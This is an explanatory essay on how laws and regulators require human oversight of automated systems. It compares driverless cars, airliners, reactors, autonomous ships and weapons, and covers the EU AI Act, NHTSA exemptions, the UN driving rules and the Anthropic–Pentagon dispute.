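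In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame after an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors and gave less attention to the misleading light at Three Mile Island and the stall warning that stopped and started on flight 447.

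After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company, although it had disabled the car's emergency braking. Prosecutors did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits Elish's problem, because paying attention would probably have helped. But it shows how unevenly the law can divide blame between a company that designs a job and the person who does it badly.

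Elish's argument undermines the case for requiring a person so that somebody is responsible. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a failure only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent it. If a rule requires a person to supervise the machine without giving them these, that person can be blamed for a failure but does not make the system safer.

### Three things a rule can demand

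Legislators can require people, such as two pilots in the cockpit, a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, or a procedure, such as writing a safety case and having somebody audit it. Engineers face much the same choice when they instruct a spacecraft.

Inspectors can easily check a rule that requires more than one pilot, but the rule blocks any design that would be safer with only one. A rule that specifies a result lets designers choose how to achieve it, as long as somebody can measure that result. Regulators can measure a vehicle's braking distance in an afternoon, but measuring its death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They therefore tend to require a procedure when they can't test the result before the machine goes on sale.

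### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

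The word "effectively" could make this a demanding rule, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could provide a stop button and a training course without showing that people press the button in time, which is the evidence Green wants.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in policing or hiring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it will not apply until 2 August 2028. The date for the first group was postponed from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. Systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design, except that public authorities' systems must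 comply by August 2030.

Article 14 also leaves out most of the machines that carry people. Cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft are on a separate list in the Act, and the EU is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each industry. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to this list too. From December 2027, Article 14 will cover an AI safety component in a city's traffic-control system but not a driverless car.

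### American cars without pedals

The US brake standard specifies both the distance within which a car must stop and the controls that operate the brakes. In the basic test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that the standard requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

In June 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only software will ever drive, but to keep the stopping-distance requirements. It has made a similar proposal for the display that shows which gear a car is in. NHTSA reasons that the display exists to help a human driver, so it doesn't serve the same safety need when nobody drives. Asking what need a requirement serves is a sensible test for any older rule, because it separates the result people wanted from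 the equipment that used to provide it.

The agency extended the comment period on the brake pedal proposal by 30 days, to late August. The pedal requirement still applies until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and a company that wants to leave the pedal out needs an exemption.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received an exemption from NHTSA on 30 July 2026 for a car with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these cars a year for two years. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this was only the second exemption of its kind for an automated vehicle and the first for one that carries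 passengers. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides.

NHTSA waived parts of eight standards that don't concern the steering wheel, the focus of the news coverage. These include the standards for wipers, rear visibility and brakes. To waive them, NHTSA had to find that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Under a condition attached to the waiver, it will issue operating permissions that can expand as the technology matures.

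A safety group objected to the evidence behind that finding. "There really was no data behind the promises," its general counsel said in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The fleet doesn't have a long crash record yet, so it is reasonable to expand permissions in steps, provided the regulator reviews the results of each step before granting the next.

The United States also has no federal standard for how well the software must drive. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for one. For now, the agency relies mainly on investigations and recalls, which begin after something has gone wrong.

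American states can require companies to keep a person available remotely. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless-car companies to staff an emergency line continuously and to fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that firefighters beside the car can speak to someone. San Francisco's dispatchers had needed this kind of access during the power cut seven months earlier.

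### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for self-driving cars. Connected Automated Driving says their central principle is that the system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

Most of the detailed requirements concern procedure. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, credible test facilities, a data recorder in each car, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. A co-chair of the drafting group explains, in meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on these measures than on pass/fail tests.

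That is a problem for American carmakers. In most countries that use the UN system, an authority approves a model before sale and can judge whether a safety case is convincing. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, supports much of the text but objects that American law requires standards in objective, measurable terms. A manufacturer can measure a car's stopping distance, but no instrument can measure whether the car is "competent and careful". However, a company can tune a car to pass an objective test that uses a fixed set of scenarios.

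The forum adopted two texts, each for a different treaty. One is for the treaty on global technical regulations. Countries that signed that treaty, including the United States, are expected to start incorporating the text into national law, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that they can decline if they explain why. The other text, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

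Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want to change how cars hand control back to people, according to an October 2026 request listed by GlobalAutoRegs. For some systems, a user who asks to take over would get control only if the car could first establish that they were available to drive.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a long-haul airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. European rules currently require two pilots for commercial flights on any jet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls.

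Research commissioned by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, concluded that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the change would be as safe with today's cockpits. The main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks for the only pilot on duty.

The sleeping pilot would be a backup who needs time to become alert. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes solo periods of 120 to 150 minutes. Pilots may already nap in their seats, but for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, in which an airliner at 850 km/h covers about 500 kilometres. If the pilot on duty passes out silently, the sleeping pilot may not find out until the solo period ends, unless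 the aircraft can detect it.

In simulator tests, grogginess had no visible effect on crews' performance after an early wake-up, but few pilots took part. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again. In another test, most participants had trouble following the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping. Several called a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially when the woken pilot was the captain.

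These findings don't prove that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they couldn't assess whether those systems would help. EASA put the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. It now plans to gather evidence by evaluating new cockpit technology on flights that keep the second pilot as a backup.

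### Fewer people at reactors and on ships

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally required a fixed number of people. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. In 2021 the commission accepted an analysis by NuScale, which designs small reactors, that three operators could run up to 12 of them from one control room.

Part 53, the commission's framework for advanced reactors, replaces the fixed staffing numbers with a plan that each company must justify. In the version published in October 2024, the lightest requirements apply to a reactor that would keep radiation within limits in an accident without any human action. Somebody must still monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately, send staff to it and start the emergency plan. The text focuses on what this person can do, so it could allow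 a remote operator if the communications link is reliable enough.

This rule bases the number of people required on what the design needs them to do. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima did not cool themselves after they were shut down. If a new design does, shutting it down is enough to make it safe, and the operator has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

Shipping rules also assume that people are aboard. The international rules for preventing collisions require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing". The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships that sets goals and leaves much of the choice of equipment to designers. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026 and a mandatory one in 2032.

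The agency's working groups kept one requirement for a person, which is that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Only one master should be responsible for a ship at any time, although several may take turns during a voyage. This meets the argument from responsibility without requiring anyone to be on board. However, the master could still become a moral crumple zone if they are responsible for more ships than they can follow.

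### Weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level. Although it is often described as requiring a human "in the loop", it doesn't use that phrase.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. A commander could therefore exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and let the weapon pick individual targets within those limits. The weapon must be able to keep to the limits. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

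Most of the requirements in the U.S. Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons concern procedure. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review many of them before formal development and again before use. Some defensive weapons supervised by an operator are exempt from this review, such as those that shoot down missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the policy is internal, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

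The AI company Anthropic wanted firmer limits, including assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's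 speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The company asked for more than the directive requires, since the directive permits autonomous weapons. Its contract terms would also have been a weak substitute for a law, because the military can buy from another supplier. The government has a real interest in weapons that no supplier can alter or withdraw during a conflict. But that interest doesn't determine how much human judgement a weapon needs, which the directive leaves mostly to the officials who review the weapon.

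Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained the agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

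"Involved" could mean anything from approving a target to approving a budget. An earlier American and Chinese statement was narrower and clearer. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement included a way to check whether the other side complies.

### Control by whom, and of what?

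On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact is so far only a proposal and is not binding.

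Any such agreement would have to define control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that it depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had control at the level of its whole service, which it could suspend, but the dispatcher on hold could not get a single car out of an ambulance's way.

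On this definition, keeping control doesn't require a person to approve every action. A city that lets driverless cars brake by themselves still has control if it can set limits on the service, see when the company breaks them, and withdraw its permission. It may have more control than a city that requires an attendant in every car, if the attendants can't react in time. A compact that specified who must be able to stop which systems, and how quickly, would be much easier to check than a promise that humans will always be in charge.

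### Why the rules differ between industries

The industries differ in how long people have to act, whether stopping is safe, how bad the worst outcome is, and who would suffer it:

| | Time to act | Is stopping safe? | Worst outcome | Who is exposed | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Often under a second | Usually | Several deaths, or a fault across a fleet | Passengers and passers-by | Results for equipment, procedures for software |
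| Airliners | Seconds to hours | No | Hundreds of deaths | Passengers and people below | Two pilots |
| Reactors | Seconds to days | Only with cooling | Contamination of a region | Neighbours, possibly for decades | Licensed operators |
| Cargo ships | Usually minutes | Often, in open water | A sinking or a large oil spill | Crews, other ships and coasts | A responsible master |
| Weapons | Seconds to days | Usually, before firing | Mass killing or a wider war | Soldiers and civilians | Commanders' judgement and official reviews |

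No rule requires a person to approve emergency braking, and the Pentagon exempts some missile defences from senior review, because these systems have little time to act. Supervision requirements for cars and airliners differ in large part because an airliner cannot stop safely in flight. Because the worst possible accident would be so severe, even a reactor that can cool itself has an operator with a way to shut it down.

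Regulators have a stronger reason to demand evidence of safety before a system goes on sale when it endangers people who never agreed to the risk and can't switch it off. Pedestrians are in this position with driverless cars. The pilot of an F-16, by contrast, accepts the risk of a faulty safeguard and can switch the safeguard off.

These factors don't explain everything. Airliners and reactors already had trained, licensed operators before anyone considered removing them, so regulators could insist that any replacement be at least as safe. Few human drivers have comparable training, so they are easier to outperform and a rule requiring them is harder to defend. Weapons fit the pattern worst. Their mistakes can be irreversible, and the civilians exposed to them have no say, yet the American directive doesn't specify how much human judgement is necessary and lets an official waive the review.
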